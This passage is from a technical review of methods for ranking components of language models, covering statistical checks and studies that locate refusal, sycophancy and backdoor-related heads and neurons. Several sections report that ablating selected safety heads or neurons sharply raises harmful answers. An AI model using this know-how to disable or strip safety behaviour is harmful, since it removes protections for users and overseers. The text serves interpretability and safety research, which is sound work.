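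This vote comes with a guarantee. If someone adds, deletes or replaces up to r examples, a component that is "in" would still win a majority of the runs, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary EAP-IG circuits, with equal or better accuracy.

With p = 0.9, r can never exceed 6, however large the dataset, so the guarantee covers a few edits but not a fresh sample or a new style of prompt. A higher p allows more edits but leaves fewer examples in each run. Still, "undecided" describes a component near the cutoff more accurately than a rank that the next sample would change.

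### Controls, held-out prompts and a score with room to move

A stable ranking can still be wrong if the experiment has a flaw. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found such a flaw in existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. Each head's output has its own section of a vector until an output matrix mixes the heads. The code set a section to zero after the mixing, so it removed a little of every head instead of one whole head. The resulting effects had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

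Huang then built a set of checks around a simple copying task, in which the model receives four words followed by the first three again and has to output the fourth.

**Held-out prompts** prevent a researcher from selecting heads that ranked high on one sample only by chance. Huang chose the top five heads using 100 prompts, then measured their effects on 100 other prompts.

**Matched controls** show the effect of ablating arbitrarily chosen heads. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set. Matching layers matters because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where removing any head might do more damage. On average, ablating a chosen head lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched ones.

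The p-value from such a comparison is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random sets and k is how many of them did at least as well as the chosen set. None of the 1,000 sets did in either comparison, so p was about 0.001.

**An unsaturated score** can still rise or fall. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing an answer. It got 0% on the arithmetic questions that Huang used for comparison, so accuracy couldn't fall. Log-probability varied in both cases. Similarly, in a refusal test, if ablating a head lowers the probability of starting with "I" from 0.95 to 0.60, a model that always picks the most likely word still starts with "I", and a yes-or-no verdict would probably miss the change.

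The heads passed these tests, but the results didn't show that they were specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, and 7.8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large. In a larger run, the difference shrank to 0.056, with a p-value of 0.274. Comparison with random controls is therefore a weak test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100.

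The order of all 144 heads was nearly the same in the two halves of Huang's data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. This is consistent with the IoU of 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found for circuits made of single connections. GPT-2 small has more than 200 times as many connections as heads, and IoU and rank correlation can give different results even for the same components. Rankings of heads are probably much more repeatable than circuits made of single connections, at least on a task this uniform.

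### Checking quick rankings against measured effects

Researchers can also check a quick ranking against direct interventions on the same components. Sheng and Fu (2026) did this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using two versions of a transformer with 1,024 heads that predicts the next step in simple formal proofs. One version was dense, and the other had 75% of its weights set to zero. Their quick score for a head counts the connections in an extracted circuit that pass information through it. For each of nine kinds of proof, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring heads were among the 100 heads with the largest measured effects.

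| Measured by | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 31 of 90 | 46 of 90 |
| Counterfactual patching | 32 of 90 | 39 of 90 |

Random choices would have given about 9 of 90, so the quick score is informative. But in three of the four comparisons, most of the selected heads weren't in the top tenth by measured effect. The selected heads were also concentrated in certain layers, so random heads drawn from the same layers would be a fairer baseline. Quick measures can also miss important heads. In their study of sycophancy, Jain and colleagues used ablation to find a head that none of six measures based on attention patterns and output size had flagged.

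Sheng and Fu also found that the rule for breaking ties can make two rankings agree. When they compared the dense and sparse models, the top-ten lists had an average IoU of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the code listed tied heads in numerical order, so the same low-numbered heads tended to appear in both lists. Breaking ties at random reduced the IoU to 0.028. When they ranked heads by measured effects instead, the IoU was 0.006, about what two random lists would give.

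### Reporting an interval for a component's rank

The bootstrap can also show how uncertain each rank is. It needs no further runs of the model if the researcher has saved every component's effect on every prompt:

1. Make a table with one row per prompt and one column per component.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement.
3. Average each column and rank the components.
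4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each component's ranks.

Drawing whole rows keeps the effects on each prompt together, which matters because a difficult prompt may change many components' effects at once.

Suppose we test five heads on 100 prompts, each head's effect has a standard deviation of half its mean, and the effects vary independently. We would expect roughly these results:

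| Head | Mean effect | Standard error | Rank | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 2 | 2–3 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.014 | 3 | 2–3 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 4 | 4–5 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.0045 | 5 | 4–5 |

Heads 2 and 3 swap ranks in about 16% of the samples, and heads 4 and 5 in about 7%, so the data support grouping the five heads into three tiers rather than giving each its own rank.

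These intervals tend to be too narrow. If two heads are equally important, any gap between them in the data is due to chance, but the bootstrap treats it as real. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) shows that the ordinary bootstrap understates uncertainty partly for this reason, and recommends drawing fewer rows than the table has. In a ranking of schools, drawing 35.5% as many rows made the intervals 58% longer on average, and the widest interval covered 81% of the possible ranks.

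Intervals calculated separately for each head are also not enough to support a claim about the top ten. If each of 144 intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true rank, we should expect about seven misses, and errors are more likely among heads chosen for their high rank. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) and *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) therefore recommend simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of all containing the true ranks and remain valid however someone selects heads from the list.

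A simple way to build these intervals is to compare every pair of heads and divide the allowed 5% error among the comparisons. A head's best possible rank is one more than the number of heads clearly above it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of heads minus the number clearly below it. Among 144 heads there are 10,296 pairs, so a gap must be about 4.6 standard errors to count as clear. Heads 1 and 2 in the table are only 4 standard errors apart. If they were the top two of 144, their intervals would overlap, and we couldn't be sure which came first.

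Less cautious methods can fail when the items being ranked are nearly tied, which is when such methods are most needed. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) found that an earlier simulation-based method reached its stated accuracy only when the true averages were far enough apart. Most heads have effects close to zero and so are nearly tied, which makes wide intervals the right result for the bottom of a ranking.

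All these intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling prompts. With a large enough sample, zero ablation and counterfactual ablation could each give a narrow interval around a different rank for the same head. A researcher therefore has to state the ablation, the behavior score and the rule for ties with the interval, and ideally repeat the calculation with a second ablation to see which heads keep their tier.

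## Do the measures agree on which components matter for safety?

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-2-7b-chat for their importance to refusal, using two ways to disable a head. The two top-ten lists had almost no heads in common. Llama-2 is an old model now, but the comparison is still useful because both rankings used the same model and scoring formula and differed only in how heads were disabled.

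### Flattening a head's attention or shrinking its output

The first method flattens a head's attention so that every token up to the current one gets equal weight. The head still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an average over those tokens. The second method shrinks the head's output almost to nothing, which is close to zero ablation.

The two lists can rank the same heads differently. Suppose that in a request of 20 tokens, head E spreads its attention evenly and adds 1.0 to the refusal score, while head F attends only to the one harmful word and adds 0.8. Shrinking lowers the score by 1.0 for E and 0.8 for F, so E ranks first. Flattening leaves E unchanged but cuts F's contribution to 0.8/20 = 0.04, so F ranks first.

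Flattening can take away more than a head contributed. Suppose each of the other 19 tokens would add −0.2 if F gave it full attention. The flattened head then adds 0.04 − 0.19 = −0.15, which pushes against refusal.

Zhou and colleagues disabled between one and five of the top heads and measured the rise in harmful answers on two sets of requests.

| Choice of heads | Rise with flattening | Rise with shrinking |
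|---|---|---|
| The same heads for every request | 58 to 72 percentage points | −1 to 3 points |
| Separate heads for each request | 28 to 66 points | 3 to 45 points |

They conclude that these heads matter because they pick out the harmful content of a request. They suggest that redundancy explains the weak effect of shrinking, since other components may take over a head's work. Spoofing is another possible explanation, since backup components might make up for a silent head but not for one that sends a misleading signal.

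This comparison can't separate the two explanations, because each method apparently disabled the heads it ranked highest. Shrinking the heads on the flattening list would help. If the model still refused, the damage from flattening would have to come from the heads' new output rather than the loss of their original output.

Noise doesn't seem to explain the low overlap between the two methods, because each method's own lists overlap more with one another. The flattening list was fairly consistent across datasets, though the shrinking list varied more. Under both methods, Llama-2's list also overlapped a good deal with the list for Vicuna, a chat model that other developers trained from the same base model.

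Another experiment suggests that ablation can conflict with measures that compare a model before and after safety training. Zhou and colleagues replaced all the attention weights in the safety-trained model with those of the base model, and it remained nearly as safe. Safety training apparently did not need to change the attention weights much. Such measures could therefore rank these heads low, although refusal depends on them.

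### A large shift is not always a shift toward compliance

Both of Zhou and colleagues' scores measure distance. For a single request, the score is the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities with and without the head. Suppose a model starts its answer with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.90, "Sorry" with 0.05 and other words with 0.05. Removing one head swaps the first two probabilities, so the model still refuses but phrases it differently. Removing another head lowers "I" to 0.60 and raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.05 to 0.35, with "Sorry" now among the other words. The scores are

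rewording: 0.90 ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90) = 2.46

compliance: 0.90 ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.35) = 0.27

The head that affects only the wording scores nine times as high as the one that affects safety.

Shrinking gave a similar result. Across a dataset, the heads that ranked highest were the ones whose removal rotated the model's internal activity the most, yet removing them raised harmful answers by at most 3 points. The score worked much better with flattening. Zhou and colleagues also flattened each of the 1,024 heads in turn and measured harmful answers directly. Most heads had a negligible effect, and the few with a large effect were the same on both sets of requests. The evidence that those few heads matter therefore doesn't depend on the unsigned score.

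A signed score would take no more computation for a single request, because the probabilities used to calculate the KL divergence also give the odds of refusal over compliance. When Yu and colleagues describe Zhou and colleagues' method, they define the score as the drop in the probability of refusal and count any increase as zero. That formula would give the rewording head a score of zero. It is a better measure of safety, but it wasn't used to produce the 2024 rankings.

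Zhou and colleagues tried to account for redundancy by searching for a group of heads. The search adds one head at a time and rescores the others with the current group disabled, so a backup head can rise in the ranking once the head it backs up is in the group. But the first step still ablates each head alone, so the search may never select either of two heads that can fully replace each other.

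### Ten datasets and one model

Even a single method can identify different weights when the harmful prompts change. Li, Su and colleagues tested methods for finding "safety regions", sets of weights that supposedly control a model's safety, in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026). They argue that such a region should be a property of the model, so a method should identify the same weights from different collections of harmful prompts.

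They ran each method on ten safety datasets, one from the method's original paper and nine sampled from a single large collection. They calculated a ten-way IoU, the number of components the method identified on all ten datasets divided by the number it identified on at least one. They then used the same method to find the components that ranked high on ordinary instructions, removed these from the components identified on each safety dataset, and measured the overlap again.

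| Basis of the score | Component | Ten-way IoU | After removing general components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, a gradient estimate of removal | Weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda, weight size times input size | Weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Shift in internal activity after removal | Neuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Size of weights added in safety training | Added weight | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

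The first three rows cover four models each and the last row covers three. A neuron here is a row or column of a weight matrix in attention or the MLP. The lowest value in the last row comes from Mistral-7B, and the values for the other two models are 0.39 and 0.45.

Li and colleagues describe these overlaps as low to moderate and conclude that current methods don't reliably identify a stable safety region. They also raise the possibility that no such region exists.

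Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce a fifth method, which looks for a block of safety layers. Its first stage worked. The model's activity on harmful prompts began to diverge from its activity on harmless ones in the middle layers, at about the same place for all ten datasets. The second stage locates the edge of the block by changing the strength of some layers and counting how many harmless requests the model then refuses. They couldn't match the original counts, and three datasets gave conflicting edges.

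The code for deciding whether an answer was a refusal wasn't available, so GPT-4 judged the answers instead. Its verdicts agreed well with a human's, with a kappa of at least 0.88 for every model. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain the conflicting edges, although a difference in judging could still account for some of the mismatch with the original counts.

Wanda has the highest overlap in the table, but this doesn't show that it is the best method. Part of a Wanda score is the size of the weight, which doesn't depend on the prompts. A ranking by weight size alone would have an IoU of 1 without containing any information about safety. SNIP scores can change more with the prompts because they use gradients.

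### What does a ten-way IoU of 0.3 mean?

A ten-way IoU is much stricter than the pairwise version. A component that is missing from one of the ten sets drops out of the numerator entirely, while a component that appears in only one set still counts in the denominator. Suppose all the sets have the same size, a share c of each set is common to all ten, and the remaining components appear in one set each. Then

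ten-way IoU = c / (c + 10(1 − c))

If c is 0.81, the IoU across all ten sets is 0.81/2.71 = 0.30. Any two of the sets share the same 81% of their components, so their pairwise IoU is 0.81/1.19 = 0.68. Ten sets that are mostly the same can therefore have an overall IoU of only 0.30.

Other arrangements also give 0.3:

| Arrangement of the ten sets | Share of each set common to all ten | Pairwise IoU |
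|---|---|---|
| Every other component is in one set | 81% | 0.68 |
| Every other component is in four sets | 52% | 0.51 on average |
| Every other component is in nine sets | 32% | 0.86 |
| Nine sets are identical and one differs | 46% | 1 among the nine, 0.30 with the tenth |

The common share can therefore be anywhere from 32% to 81%. But if the sets are equal in size, a ten-way IoU of 0.3 means that two sets share at least about two-thirds of their components on average. The common share could be as high as 80% to 90% for SNIP, whose IoU ranges from 0.28 to 0.46, and 92% to 96% for Wanda.

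Li and colleagues' results suggest that one unusual dataset caused part of the low overlap. Using the neuron method on Llama-3-8B and leaving out general components, they started with one dataset and added the others one at a time. Adding the dataset from the original paper last lowered the IoU by 23.7%, compared with 3.3% when one of the nine similar samples was added last. Its IoU with each of the other datasets was also at least 0.10 lower than the IoU of any other pair.

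The neurons identified as important changed with the source of the prompts, which is more worrying than random variation between samples. A developer might care about this because attackers won't all draw their prompts from the same collection. Still, it's different from finding ten unrelated sets of neurons.

The subject of the prompts also mattered, at least for some methods. When Li and colleagues gave each dataset a single subject, such as drugs or cybercrime, datasets with similar meanings led to similar sets of weights. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, but only 0.12 to 0.28 for the neuron method. With five subjects, there were only ten pairs to compare.

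Some of the variation also comes from the cutoff. For SNIP in Llama-2-7B, the ten-way IoU was 0.29 for the top 1% of weights and 0.42 for the top 9%. Wanda's rose from 0.57 to 0.72 over the same range. Neither cutoff is more correct, so a report of a safety region's stability needs to include the region's size.

### Why the overlap falls without general components

In every method, the overlap fell after Li and colleagues removed the components that also ranked high on ordinary instructions. This doesn't mean that the safety sets became less stable. Suppose each of ten sets has 100 components, of which 81 are common to all and 19 are unique. If 50 of the common components also matter for ordinary instructions, removing them leaves 31 common and 19 unique components per set:

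before: 81 / (81 + 190) = 0.30

after: 31 / (31 + 190) = 0.14

Nothing about the remaining components has changed. The IoU fell because the components that all the sets agreed on were mainly general ones.

A ranking can look stable across sets of harmful prompts and still not be a list of components specific to safety. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so components that support understanding will rank high on any such set.

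Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, found the same pattern with an ablation score. They measured how far disabling each neuron moved a model's output, and took the top 3% in each layer. They counted each row or column of an attention matrix as a neuron and left out the MLPs. The top sets for harmful and ordinary prompts overlapped by more than 90%, and the researchers called the small remainder safety neurons.

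Taking the top neurons on harmful prompts and removing those that are also top neurons on ordinary prompts is a crude way to find neurons specific to harmful prompts. It keeps a neuron that falls just inside the cutoff on harmful prompts and just outside it on ordinary ones, but removes one that ranks first on harmful prompts and barely makes the cutoff on ordinary ones, even though the second neuron's ranks differ much more. Ranking neurons by the difference between their two scores would avoid this.

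### Safety neurons in several languages

Despite that weakness, the selected neurons affected refusal. Zhang and colleagues disabled them in two models and tested the models on harmful requests in several languages. They also tested the neurons that a language shares with English, because models tend to be safer in English than in languages with less training data.

| Model and neurons disabled | Harmful answers, intact model | Random neurons disabled | Selected neurons disabled |
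|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, safety neurons, all languages | 15.6% | 15.4% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety neurons, all languages | 30.2% | 31.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, neurons shared with English, other languages | 18.1% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, neurons shared with English, other languages | 34.3% | 34.4% | 40.7% |

A language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request, so these increases reflect greater compliance and not just large changes in the output. Ranking by the unsigned score therefore identified neurons with a signed effect on compliance.

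The random controls are weak because every safety neuron comes from the top 3% on harmful prompts, while most random neurons come from the other 97% and probably have little effect on the model's output. A fairer control would be neurons that rank equally high on both kinds of prompt. If disabling those also increased harmful answers, the effect wouldn't be specific to the neurons left after the subtraction.

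In Zhang and colleagues' tests on two benchmarks, disabling the shared neurons raised harmful answers by 6 to 12 percentage points, compared with 26 to 37 points for disabling all the safety neurons. These results don't support their claims that safety outside English depends mainly on the shared neurons and that disabling them does comparable damage to disabling all the safety neurons. The two averages cover slightly different sets of languages, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

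They also used the ranking to improve safety by retraining only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of each model's parameters, on harmful requests and refusals in several languages. As a control, they retrained the same number of random neurons. On one benchmark, harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 30.2% to 0.2% with the selected neurons and to 5.2% with random ones, so retraining random neurons achieved more than four-fifths of the reduction. The ranking made more difference in Qwen3-8B, where the rate fell from 15.6% to 1.1% with the selected neurons but only to 9.6% with random ones.

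### Attention patterns and ablation in a study of sycophancy

Different measures also disagree about which components matter for sycophancy, as they do for refusal. In a July 2026 study, Jain and colleagues examined 96 attention heads in six layers of Gemma-2-9B. They compared six measures of a head's attention and output with the effect of ablating the head.

The measures disagreed in both directions. One head changed its attention more than any other when the prompt called for sycophancy, but removing (ablating) it barely affected the model's predictions. Jain and colleagues think its attention changed as a result of sycophancy and didn't contribute to it. Another head was identified by ablation but not by its change in attention. Removing it disrupted agreement out of warmth 2.34 times as much as the average for the other two kinds of sycophancy.

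The second head also had the highest "specificity" score in the study, between 13 and 23, but that score is hard to interpret. It is the effect of replacing a head's output with zeros divided by the effect of replacing it with the head's average output. A high score therefore means that the average did little damage compared with zeros, so it was a good replacement. Jain and colleagues instead read a high score as a sign that the head carries information the average can't replace.

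The head may therefore write nearly the same output on every prompt, like head P in the earlier comparison of ablations. That would also explain why the other measures missed it, since they measure differences between sycophantic and neutral prompts. The 2.34 is better evidence that the head matters more for one kind of sycophancy, though it doesn't show that the head's own output changes.

The results for groups of heads are also open to more than one reading. Jain and colleagues divided the effect of removing several heads together by the sum of their separate effects:

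| Heads removed | Joint effect divided by the sum of single effects |
|---|---|
| Three pairs they call synergistic | 1.43 to 1.74 |
| Three pairs they call redundant | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| Top six heads | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Top ten heads | 0.96 to 1.48 |

They interpret a ratio below 1 as evidence that heads can replace each other, but heads that back each other up produce a ratio above 1, as in the earlier examples of joint ablation. So the pairs they call synergistic look more like backups than the pairs they call redundant do.

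The effects here are KL divergences, which add up in an unusual way even when heads don't interact. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the model's logits. Suppose two heads each shift a logit by δ when removed, for a divergence of kδ² each:

same direction: k(2δ)² / 2kδ² = 2

unrelated directions: 2kδ² / 2kδ² = 1

opposite directions: 0 / 2kδ² = 0

The ratio for a pair can thus fall between 0 and 2 even if the heads don't interact, and all six reported pairs are within that range. The ratio would be low for heads with opposite effects and high for heads with similar effects. A signed score, such as the difference in logits between a sycophantic answer and an honest one, would distinguish interaction between the heads from the direction of their effects.

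The average effect of removing one of the top six heads is one-sixth, or 0.17, of the sum of their individual effects. Removing all six together moved the model's predictions only about 1.0 to 1.4 times as far as that average. The heads may compensate for each other, or their effects may cancel. Adding four more heads raised the joint effect on warm agreement about twelvefold, so a conclusion about redundancy can depend heavily on how many heads are included.

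The top ten heads together had at most 4.4% of the effect of removing a whole layer. Removing a layer damages much besides sycophancy, so this is a demanding comparison, but it suggests the ranking accounts for only a small part of what the model does.

### Searching for heads, neurons or both

The answer can also depend on which kinds of component the method can select. In SafeSeek, Yu and colleagues give each component an on-off switch and train all the switches together to find a small set that controls a behavior. They ran the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three choices of component.

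| Components in the search | Share of heads removed | Share of neurons removed | Harmful answers, familiar kind of request | Harmful answers, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| Heads only | 8.89% | Not searched | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Neurons only | Not searched | 0.32% | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% | 0.79% | 96.9% | 81.5% |

Searching among neurons alone produced a small set whose removal weakened refusal as much as removing the mixed set did on familiar requests, and more on agent tasks. Removing the heads-only set weakened refusal less but harmed general ability more. It lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 points for either of the other sets.

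This comparison is between fine and coarse units as much as between attention and MLPs, so it doesn't show that attention is unimportant for refusal. In their neurons-only search, Yu and colleagues count the outputs of every weight matrix as neurons, including those inside attention heads. That search can therefore select the useful part of a head and leave the rest alone, while a heads-only search must remove the whole head. Neurons again did better in a separate test of removing a backdoor from the same model. Removing the selected neurons eliminated the backdoor on familiar prompts, while removing the selected heads left it working 6.6% of the time.

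Yu and colleagues also looked for a set that would be enough for safety by itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, this set contained 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons. The mixed set in the table has nearly ten times as many heads but fewer neurons, so the two sets can't be identical, although the paper gives them the same name. The same conflict arose in the toy network with four heads, where the best pair to keep was different from the most damaging pair to remove.

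With only the small set intact, the model gave no harmful answers, but a model that produces nonsense would also give none. Yu and colleagues recognize this problem in another experiment, where they attribute a backdoor success rate of zero to the model's collapse. A more convincing test of the small set would check whether the model refuses harmful requests coherently and treats harmless ones differently.

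Yu and colleagues describe several of the earlier scores they criticize, including attribution patching, contrasts in neuron activity and Zhou and colleagues' score for heads. But they don't report how many components their sets share with those rankings, or how much damage switching off the same number of top-ranked components would do. Training all the switches together is a reasonable response to redundancy, but these experiments don't show how much it improves on a simple ranking.

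### Which comparisons are missing?

None of these studies used all four kinds of measure (magnitude, gradient attribution, ablation and Shapley values) to score the same components of one model for refusal. Li and colleagues came closest, with measures of the first three kinds, but they compared each method only with itself across datasets. They applied SNIP, a gradient measure, and Wanda, a magnitude measure, to individual weights in the same models with the same cutoffs. The intersection over union (IoU) of the weights selected by each would have shown whether the two measures agree.

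None of the five studies uses Shapley values. The closest comparison with single ablation is Ghorbani and Zou's work on image classifiers, where removing the top filters by Shapley value did more damage than removing the top filters by single ablation. The five studies don't test whether the same is true of refusal, even though redundancy is one of their main explanations for heads that appear unimportant.

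The full comparison would be easiest for attention heads because a typical 8-billion-parameter model has only about a thousand of them. Every method would need to use the same prompts, the same signed score for refusal and, where it replaces a head's output, the same replacement. Otherwise, a disagreement between two families of methods could come from one of those choices, as it did when Zhou and colleagues changed only how they disabled a head.

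Researchers would also need to run each measure on two separate samples of prompts. Suppose that, for both gradient attribution and ablation, the top-ten lists from the two samples share eight heads. If the gradient and ablation lists share seven, sampling noise could explain most of the difference. If they share only two, the measures rank the heads differently for reasons beyond sampling noise.
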